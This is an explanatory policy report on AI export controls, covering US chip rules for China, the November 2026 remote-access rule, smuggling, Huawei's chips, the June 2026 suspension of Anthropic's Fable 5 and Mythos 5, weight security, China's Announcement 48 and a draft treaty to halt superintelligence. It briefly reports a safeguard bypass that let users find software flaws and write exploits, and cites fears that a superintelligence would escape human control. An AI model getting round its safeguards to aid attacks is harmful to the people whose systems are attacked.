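The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced the first export control on model weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, unless the developer had published the weights.

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025. Nvidia and several governments in the middle group objected, and shortly before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. It kept the older controls on China. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports.

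### Selling to China again

American policy on which chips China could buy then changed direction twice. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. By August the government had agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) went further and agreed to consider, case by case, exports of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Eligible chips had to be below 21,000 TPP, an independent laboratory had to test them, and a company could send China no more than half as much of a product as it sold in the United States.

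Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia have less reason to switch to Huawei. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which help it build better frontier models. The Chinese government has also limited imports. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs had told agents that H200s could not enter the country, although officials later let a few large companies order some. US controls are therefore not the only reason China lacks chips.

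### Renting instead of buying

A developer can also use chips without owning them. A Chinese company can rent time on a data centre in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and download the trained model's weights. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

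For years the American government treated selling remote access to computing capacity as legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that this was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The government changed its position in November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this wording reflects a disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

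The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another embargoed country. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. Foreign data centres must find out who owns their customers. If a centre refuses to explain how it checks this, the supplier must assume that it needs a licence.

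The rule also covers chips already abroad. Operators need a licence to start renting to Chinese companies above the threshold, and those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This threat should worry most operators, because they will want the next generation of chips.

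Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, because the bureau considers smuggling through these countries more likely than usual. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The same rule formally rescinded the framework of January 2025, including its country groups and control on weights.

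The new threshold is roughly equal to 750 H100s. If each performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed and the developer gets 40% of that, a year's training comes to

750 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This is about a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at which the old framework controlled weights.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Time on 750 H100s |
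|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 months |
| Largest Chinese runs in Epoch's data | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 years |
| The old framework's limit for weights | 10<sup>26</sup> | 11 years |
| Grok 4 (Epoch's speculative estimate) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 53 years |

A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power abroad to train another DeepSeek-V3, though not a competitive frontier model. It could perhaps also rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and use them for separate experiments or to serve customers. They would be of little use for a single large training run, which needs fast connections between chips. Newer chips use up the allowance sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 12 million TPP covers only about 330 of them.

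The bureau will decide each licence application individually, so it may approve some. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show on a social media site. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The bureau now relies on its existing powers over how people use exported chips, and a data centre that loses its Chinese customers may well ask a court whether those powers cover remote access.

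### Evidence of a compute gap

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In Epoch's 2025 dataset of large computing clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15%.

The gap in training compute is also large. According to Epoch's data, as reported in October 2026, the largest Chinese runs used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 years earlier. If Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is roughly right, xAI used 25 times as much in 2025. Chinese developers often publish the numbers needed for an estimate, whereas Epoch has to guess more about the leading American models. But Epoch can't count undisclosed Chinese runs, so the real gap may be smaller.

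Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of computing power. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its being trained with less compute than the leading closed models. Developers might blame a shortage to excuse disappointing results, but Liang gave his interview before DeepSeek was famous, and companies don't usually advertise weaknesses in their own products.

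The controls may not have caused the whole gap, because American companies spend several times as much on data centres as Chinese ones. Mistral, the leading French developer, could always buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, yet it has trained its models on far less compute than the American leaders. Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer than Mistral, so without the controls they would probably have bought many more chips, but perhaps not as many as Microsoft or Google.

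### Smuggling

Chinese companies found ways around the first controls almost immediately. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions that the speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented Nvidia chips through third parties, and that the facial-recognition company SenseTime has been accused of buying banned components through intermediaries.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A developer with 140,000 H100s in one place could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three weeks. No known Chinese run has come close to that size, so either the middle estimate is too high or the chips are spread among many buyers who use them for other things.

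The prosecuted cases are much smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department accused a network of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which would be about 5,000 chips at typical prices. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. American officials have also been looking into Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of deals worth $12 billion, and some of those chips may have gone to China. These are only allegations so far, but if they are true, a single customer would matter more than dozens of smuggling rings.

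Prices are a better guide than court cases to whether the controls make chips scarce. In July 2025 the Financial Times found that Chinese dealers had sold at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in three months. It also reported that a rack of eight B200s cost about 50% more in China than in the United States. A buyer with enough money could therefore get banned chips, but the same budget bought about a third fewer than in the United States. Smuggled chips also come without Nvidia's technical support, and a developer may struggle to collect tens of thousands of the same chip.

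Foreign branches of Chinese companies may have provided another route. In May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to these branches. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023, but some sellers seem to have thought it had lapsed along with the framework. If they misunderstood the rule for a year, it probably did little to stop these sales during that time.

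### Chinese chips

In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. American controls were supposed to keep SMIC from making anything so advanced. SMIC made the processor with older lithography machines, which have to print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error, so the chips cost more and fewer of them work.

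Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, could do about 80% as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100. Huawei sells a system that connects 384 of these Ascend chips. It can outperform Nvidia's best 72-chip system of the time but uses about four times as much electricity, which is less of a problem in China than in many other countries.

Huawei has had more trouble producing enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei's chips for the year would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's, and expected that percentage to fall. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, but HBM shortages and the number of faulty chips from SMIC could keep it from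 reaching that target.

Even these figures overstate what Chinese factories could do without help. In 2024 TSMC discovered that it had been making parts for Huawei's AI chips that another company had ordered. American officials later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these parts. The United States responded with a rule that requires chip factories to presume an advanced design is restricted unless they have good reason to think otherwise. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China was still asking the bureau to confirm that the rule was in force (*Moolenaar*, 2026). The bureau tightened it in November.

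Software is another obstacle. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried, with government encouragement, to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. DeepSeek still planned to run the model on Huawei's chips. Running a model puts less strain on the connections between chips than training does, and a company can do it on many small groups of chips, so Chinese chips will probably replace Nvidia's for running models before they do for training.

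### Did the controls buy a lead or create a rival?

Defenders of the controls can cite the compute gap, developers' complaints and the price of smuggled chips. They can also argue that the gap should widen, because Nvidia keeps improving its chips while SMIC has to work without the best chipmaking machines. When the bureau tightened its rules in 2023, the research firm Rhodium Group's *All In* described the move as a bet that time and innovation were on the American side.

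Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei than any subsidy could have. Before 2022, a Chinese developer had no good reason to choose an unproven local chip over Nvidia's. Now it has to consider that Washington might cut off its supply of Nvidia chips at any time. Developers also have more to gain from using less compute when chips are scarce. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, wrote special code to work around the slow links between H800 chips.

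However, China already wanted its own chips before the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates China's national chip policy to 2014, when the government set out to lead the world in every part of the industry by 2030. The controls can only have sped up that effort. American developers also want to save compute, and they can read DeepSeek's papers, so a shortage in China may make developers everywhere more efficient.

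Both sides may be right about different periods. Chip controls could slow AI training in China for five years but also create a protected market for Huawei, leaving the United States with less influence after ten. Whether the controls are worthwhile would then depend on what happens in the first five years, so someone who expects a decisive breakthrough in AI soon will value the early lead far more than someone who expects decades of ordinary competition.

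It would be more useful to compare developers that the controls affect differently than to measure the present gap, which everyone agrees exists and so can't settle the argument. The rule of November 2026 makes this possible, since it abruptly restricts the companies that rented chips abroad and should have less effect on those that mostly used chips in China. If the first group's next models are later or worse relative to the second group's, controls on computing power do slow training. Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 may be an early example, though Zhipu also faced new obstacles to distillation. The comparison would need care, because the companies that rented most were among the largest and could find substitutes more easily.

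Testing the claim about substitution requires a different comparison, between Chinese AI chips and the many older kinds of chip that China makes but foreign companies may also freely sell there. If Chinese AI chips have gained customers at home much faster than the older Chinese chips since 2022, and faster than they did before 2022, the controls are a likely reason. Chinese orders for the H200 could also help test the claim, because companies that preferred local chips would leave their H200 quotas unused even when the Chinese government let them buy. So far, that government's interference makes the orders hard to interpret.

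### The next model and the last one

Controls on chips are much better suited to slowing the training of the next frontier model than to keeping people from using an existing one. Anyone in China can already download Kimi K3. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes up four bits, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 18 H100s, or perhaps 24 to leave spare memory for running it. The 750 chips that a Chinese company can still rent abroad without triggering the new rule could run about 30 copies at once.

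That would be too few to serve a country but plenty for a team of hackers or military analysts. The reasons given for the controls in 2022 were largely about such users. Weapons designers don't need a frontier model either, since the American laboratories ran their simulations on far weaker computers. The controls can delay when the Chinese military gets a better model, but they can do very little about the models and software it already has.

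A shortage of chips does limit how many people can use a model at the same time. In January 2026 Zhipu restricted new subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of computing capacity. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said the same month that serving customers took up most of his company's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on its next generation of models. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training, and a company short of both chips and revenue will find it hard to turn customers away.

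## Can a state withhold or recall a trained AI model?

Once a developer has trained a model, a shortage of chips does little to keep other people from using it. A government can still try to control who has the model, but whether it succeeds depends mostly on where the weights are.

| Where the weights are | What outsiders have | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's computers, which answer questions over the internet | Answers only | Order the developer to stop serving some or all users |
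| In private storage at the developer, and perhaps at a few partners | Nothing, unless someone leaks or steals a copy | Forbid transfers and demand better security |
| On public websites, for anyone to download | The model itself | Make new downloads and commercial hosting harder, and try to stop the next release |

A company that serves a model online usually keeps the weights private, so if the government orders the company to shut off the service, outsiders keep only the answers they have already collected.

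### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a more specialised model, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent the company a private letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model.

The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export (a *deemed export*). Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its customers were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task.

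Officials acted after Amazon warned them of a way around the models' safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that the method let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the administration complained Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, so outsiders have had little evidence for judging the dispute.

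A second letter on 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Many of these organisations run or defend American infrastructure. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. The department lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day, with additional safeguards. In July only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5.

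If the government wanted Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, the letter probably worked, although Axios notes that nobody has explained exactly how the company met the original concerns. The letter did much less to keep Fable 5 from foreign spies, who had three days to try the model before Anthropic switched it off and could try it again in July.

### Was access to the models an export?

The department often sends such private letters, known as "is-informed" letters. They normally tell a company that it needs a licence to deal with particular customers, such as a Chinese chipmaker with suspected links to weapons programmes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

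The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

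Mayer Brown raises several doubts about these grounds:

- A customer who uses a model online receives answers, while the software stays where it is. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export.
- The bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress.
- The law defines controlled technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any such item.
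- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter restricted people from all of them, allies included.

The department could reasonably answer that a restriction on Russians alone would be easy to avoid, because a Russian agent can open an account in Canada. But that is a reason to check customers more carefully, and it doesn't make a Canadian lawyer a military intelligence risk. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

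More generally, export law fits hosted models poorly because it was written for a known seller who sends a fixed design to a known buyer. A hosted model produces new text for anyone who asks, and some of that text may be controlled technical information, according to another article in Just Security. Neither the company nor the government can list in advance what the model will export.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interdepartmental review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process. He added that the government had itself assessed the models' risks.

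Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick about this in a letter of 18 June 2026. They pointed out that the section on emerging technologies has its own requirements for consulting other departments and notifying the public. Kessler's answer about licences doesn't settle whether the department met those requirements. The four also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same dangerous ability. If they did, switching off Fable 5 would have inconvenienced its customers without removing the danger.

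The standing rules have since loosened, because the November rule on renting chips also ended the control on closed weights, as Holland & Knight notes. To restrict another model, officials will probably have to write another letter.

### Review before release

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before releasing it. Officials and the developer can choose "trusted partners" who also get the model early. The order also called for a formal process for assessing models' cyber abilities by a deadline in August.

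The system hardly seems entirely voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Another developer said on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step. OpenAI said the reviews of its own model were not sustainable.

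In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, similarly complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler replied to another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

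Kessler's preference has some practical merit. A department can write a letter in a day, while a public rule can take months, and a dangerous model may do harm in that time. But the government could publish criteria and still act quickly in individual cases. Developers would then know beforehand which abilities are likely to cause trouble and could test for them.

### Countries that depend on foreign models

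President Macron raised the matter in June at a G7 lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He said that the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it would both suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In India, Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* described the restrictions on foreign researchers as paradoxical, because the United States had built its lead partly on foreign talent.

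Woodward and Rogoyski think the most serious exposure is in cyber defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in the 18 months to early 2026, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. Defenders can use such models too. In 2025 a Google system found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Google had it fixed before they could use it. A country would be in a poor position if the people attacking it had the best models and its defenders didn't. The danger is still mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords.

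Few countries can solve this problem by training their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training the leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, the successor to today's $100 million training run would cost between $3.2 billion and $53 billion in five years. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest more modest steps, such as negotiating guarantees of access, pooling resources with neighbours, and running open-weight models in domestic data centres. Guarantees would have limits, though. The United States let its allies use GPS for decades, but Europe still paid for its own satellite navigation system.

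### Keeping weights private

If somebody steals a model's weights, the government can no longer withhold the model by switching off the service. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues described five levels of security against such theft, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They recommended that developers keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems, let far fewer people reach them, guard against dishonest employees, and pay outsiders to test the defences. They thought that reaching the highest level would take years of work and government help.

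The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how quickly data could leave the systems that hold its weights. A 1.4-terabyte file, about the size of Kimi K3, takes 31 hours to send at 100 megabits a second but about 130 days at one megabit a second, which gives defenders much more time to notice a theft.

However, a developer must load weights onto chips to use them, and a popular service needs copies in many data centres. Each additional site, engineer or partner adds another way for the weights to leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then many people had them.

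Developers also withhold models on their own initiative. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text. Two graduate students published their own version of the same size that August. OpenAI released its version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger was probably smaller than OpenAI had feared, so it is hard to show that the delay did much good, though it did little harm.

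The case for a limited release was stronger in April 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. It gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the company restricted access because it feared others would use the model to exploit such flaws.

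About four months later, the open-weight GLM-5.3 did roughly as well on a test of writing exploits. If that test is a fair guide, defenders had this ability about four months before most attackers did. This is useful if they can repair their software in that time. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that models now find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, defenders would end the four months with a long list of known but unfixed flaws.

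### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can delete the original weights and change the licence, but this does not affect copies that other people have already downloaded. The developer also can't rely on those copies to refuse dangerous requests, because users can get around the safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

A government could still make a published model less convenient to use by ordering websites to remove the file and forbidding cloud companies to run it for customers. Most businesses would probably comply, and many casual users would lose interest. But these measures would have little effect on a criminal group that already had the file and a few dozen chips. The government's best remaining hope might be that the model goes out of date. For example, defenders can repair the flaws it can exploit, but this takes effort and doesn't help against every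 misuse.

A state would have trouble controlling even an unpublished model. Barnett argues that if a developer found its new model alarmingly capable and agreed to destroy it, other states could not verify that it had done so. The model would be a file of about one terabyte, which is easy to copy, and ordinary training produces many copies anyway. To save time, developers train several copies at once on different chips and combine what they learn. They also save the weights regularly, in files called *checkpoints*, so that they can resume after a fault.

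If a developer uses 50,000 chips and spreads each copy of a model over 1,000 of them, it has 50 copies at a time. If it also saves a checkpoint every day for 100 days, it produces another 100 files, and the last few will be almost as capable as the finished model. Backups add more copies. An inspector could watch the developer erase all of these and still not know whether somebody had already made another.

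Nuclear disarmament is easier to verify in this respect. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could compare the enriched uranium it declared with the amount its plant could have produced. If enough uranium for a bomb had been missing, that would have been a warning. Copying weights uses up no scarce material, so inspectors have no similar total to compare with the number of declared copies.

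Barnett considers tamper-proof records of everything that happens during training, but thinks somebody might still extract the weights from the hardware. He points out that the developer is best placed to do this. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, other states would have to monitor the chips that could run it. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but would struggle to prove that they had succeeded.

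A company that really deletes a model still leaves thieves with fewer copies to steal. But it is hard to convince a rival that the model is gone, and the rival may keep its own copy because it suspects that everyone else has kept one too.

### China's Announcement 48

China starts from a different position because its developers publish many of their best weights. The Ministry of Commerce maintains a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, it and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposed 40 additions. Of these, 23 concern AI, with six export bans and 17 licence requirements, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

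The bans cover models trained on "core data", the category that China treats as most sensitive, and tools for writing malicious code that could attack defence systems or critical infrastructure, among other things. The licences matter more for ordinary developers. A company would need one to export a leading model's weights or the core know-how behind it, which includes checkpoints, source code, the design of the network and methods of making training more efficient. The requirement would apply to any model that meets one of these conditions:

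- its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

ChinaTalk (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, while four had reached the second, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The two thresholds give such different results because of a design called *mixture of experts*, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training compute in FLOP is

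6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters and, judging by its name, uses 95 billion of them for each token. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. If the model used all its parameters for each token, about seven trillion tokens would be enough. A threshold based on compute alone would therefore miss many of the large models that Chinese companies build. But developers can choose how many parameters a model has, so they may start to build models with just under two trillion.

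The top-ten condition is the vaguest. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. Officials could probably include almost any prominent model by choosing a suitable ranking.

The proposal does not cover weights that are already public or access through websites, apps and other online services. China would therefore control transfers of unreleased weights but let foreigners use the running models. The American letter of June did nearly the reverse, restricting use of models whose weights Anthropic had never offered to anyone. The Chinese version fits the usual meaning of an export more easily, and it leaves Chinese companies free to earn money from foreign customers.

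One part took effect at once, on 16 October. Companies must now register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of them. The requirement also covers transfers already under way. ChinaTalk connects the condition on foreign owners to Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the companies had to reverse the deal after Chinese regulators intervened.

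How much the licences would restrict open-weight releases depends on how officials grant them. According to Shivam, a ministry spokesperson said that open-source AI developers would be cleared as soon as they filed. If so, the licence would mostly be a way for the government to keep a record. But Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this promise would mean in practice. A government that clears every application today could start refusing them after a serious cyberattack without changing the law. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so now.

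Developers also have a reason to publish quickly, since weights made public before the rules take effect are exempt. Because of this exemption, the government can realistically stop a given model only before its release.

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November and had probably not finished the catalogue by early December. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), dated 20 November, describes the list of technologies and the scope of registration as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the additions as a proposal.

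### Where controls on open models might still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most likely chokepoints are the developer before it publishes, the companies that run large models for others, and chip suppliers.

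A state can do most by acting on the developer, because only one organisation has the weights and officials know where to find it. In the United States, though, requiring a licence to publish weights might be unconstitutional. A judge held in the 1990s that the source code of an encryption program was speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is uncertain whether weights are speech too, and advises the government to build protections for speech into any licensing system either way. A court might well distinguish source code, which programmers read to understand a method, from weights, which are trillions of numbers that no one can read.

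Developers could in theory check who downloads a model and turn away foreigners. An article in Just Security objects that such checks would destroy the open access that makes these models useful, while doing little about foreign risks. The checks would also fail once any approved person shared the file, and Meta's experience with Llama suggests that this might happen soon.

For the largest models, it is more practical to regulate cloud companies. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s, so most of its users rent access from companies that have them. A government could require these companies to check their customers, watch for attacks or stop offering a particular model. Such rules would affect many ordinary users and some careless criminals, but not a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre. Smaller models can also run on equipment that no regulator is likely to monitor.

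None of this requires a ban. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The United States can most easily enforce such a requirement on American developers, who no longer lead in open models. Another article, in Just Security, warns that if the government stopped these developers from publishing their models, many users would choose Chinese ones instead.

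### Do sudden controls drive users to rivals?

In July 2026 the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued in *Fable of the Mythos Saga* that ad hoc American controls on AI models could help China. Customers who fear that the US government will cut off their access have a reason to choose a model it can't control. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3 a month later.

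A hypothetical company saves $1 million a year by using the best American model instead of an open-weight one, but would lose $5 million if the service suddenly stopped. It should choose the open-weight model if it thinks the chance of losing the service in a given year is above 20%. With six months' notice, it could prepare a replacement and might lose only $500,000. It should then keep the American model even if it is sure it will lose access. In this example, the lack of warning gives the company more reason to leave than the government's power to withdraw the model.

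It is hard to tell how many customers have left for this reason. Businesses were already moving quickly to Chinese models before June, mainly because they are cheap, so a high Chinese share afterwards is weak evidence that the letter had any effect. A faster shift among foreign customers than among American ones would be better evidence, but the order switched off Fable 5 for Americans too, so that comparison would understate the effect.

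Chinese models also carry some political risk. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Peterson Institute, note that Beijing might restrict future models if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A foreign company could keep using the weights it had downloaded, but it would fall behind as better models came out. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees another kind of dependence, in which China gives away the weights and sells the technology around them, much as Huawei did with telephone networks.

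A government can reliably withdraw an AI system from nearly everyone only while the model is still hosted. If a model really could help someone cause a catastrophe, the power to stop its release or switch it off would be worth losing some foreign business. The benefit of switching it off is smaller if a rival will publish something similar within a few months, though how much smaller depends on how well defenders use that time.

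The Peterson Institute's objection is therefore strongest when officials act without warning, for unpublished reasons, on models that resemble others still on sale, and much weaker when they act rarely, under known criteria, on a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download. The government has not released enough evidence to show which description fits Fable 5 better. It let the model return within three weeks, which suggests that the danger was either modest or fairly easy to reduce.

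## Could governments stop AI research itself?

Withdrawing one dangerous model does little good if another developer trains a similar one a few months later. Some researchers therefore want governments to agree that nobody will train such models, and to stop research that would make them easier to train. The fullest plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organisation where Barnett works.

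They define *superintelligence* as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They think anyone who built one with methods like today's would probably lose control of it, and that it could well kill everyone. They want a halt until researchers know how to prevent this, which might take decades. They also think every country would have to take part. If the United States stopped alone, they expect a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

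### The draft treaty

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work.

1. **Cap training.** Members would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer would submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve. Smaller runs would need no permission.
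2. **Gather the chips.** Within 120 days, members would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands.
3. **Track new chips.** Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to its data centre. A factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.
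4. **Check how people use them.** Running existing models would stay legal. Inspectors could insist on slow cables between chips, which would hamper training much more than running a model. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.
5. **Limit research.** Members would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.
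6. **Enforce the rules.** Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb a facility, including one in a country that had never joined, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

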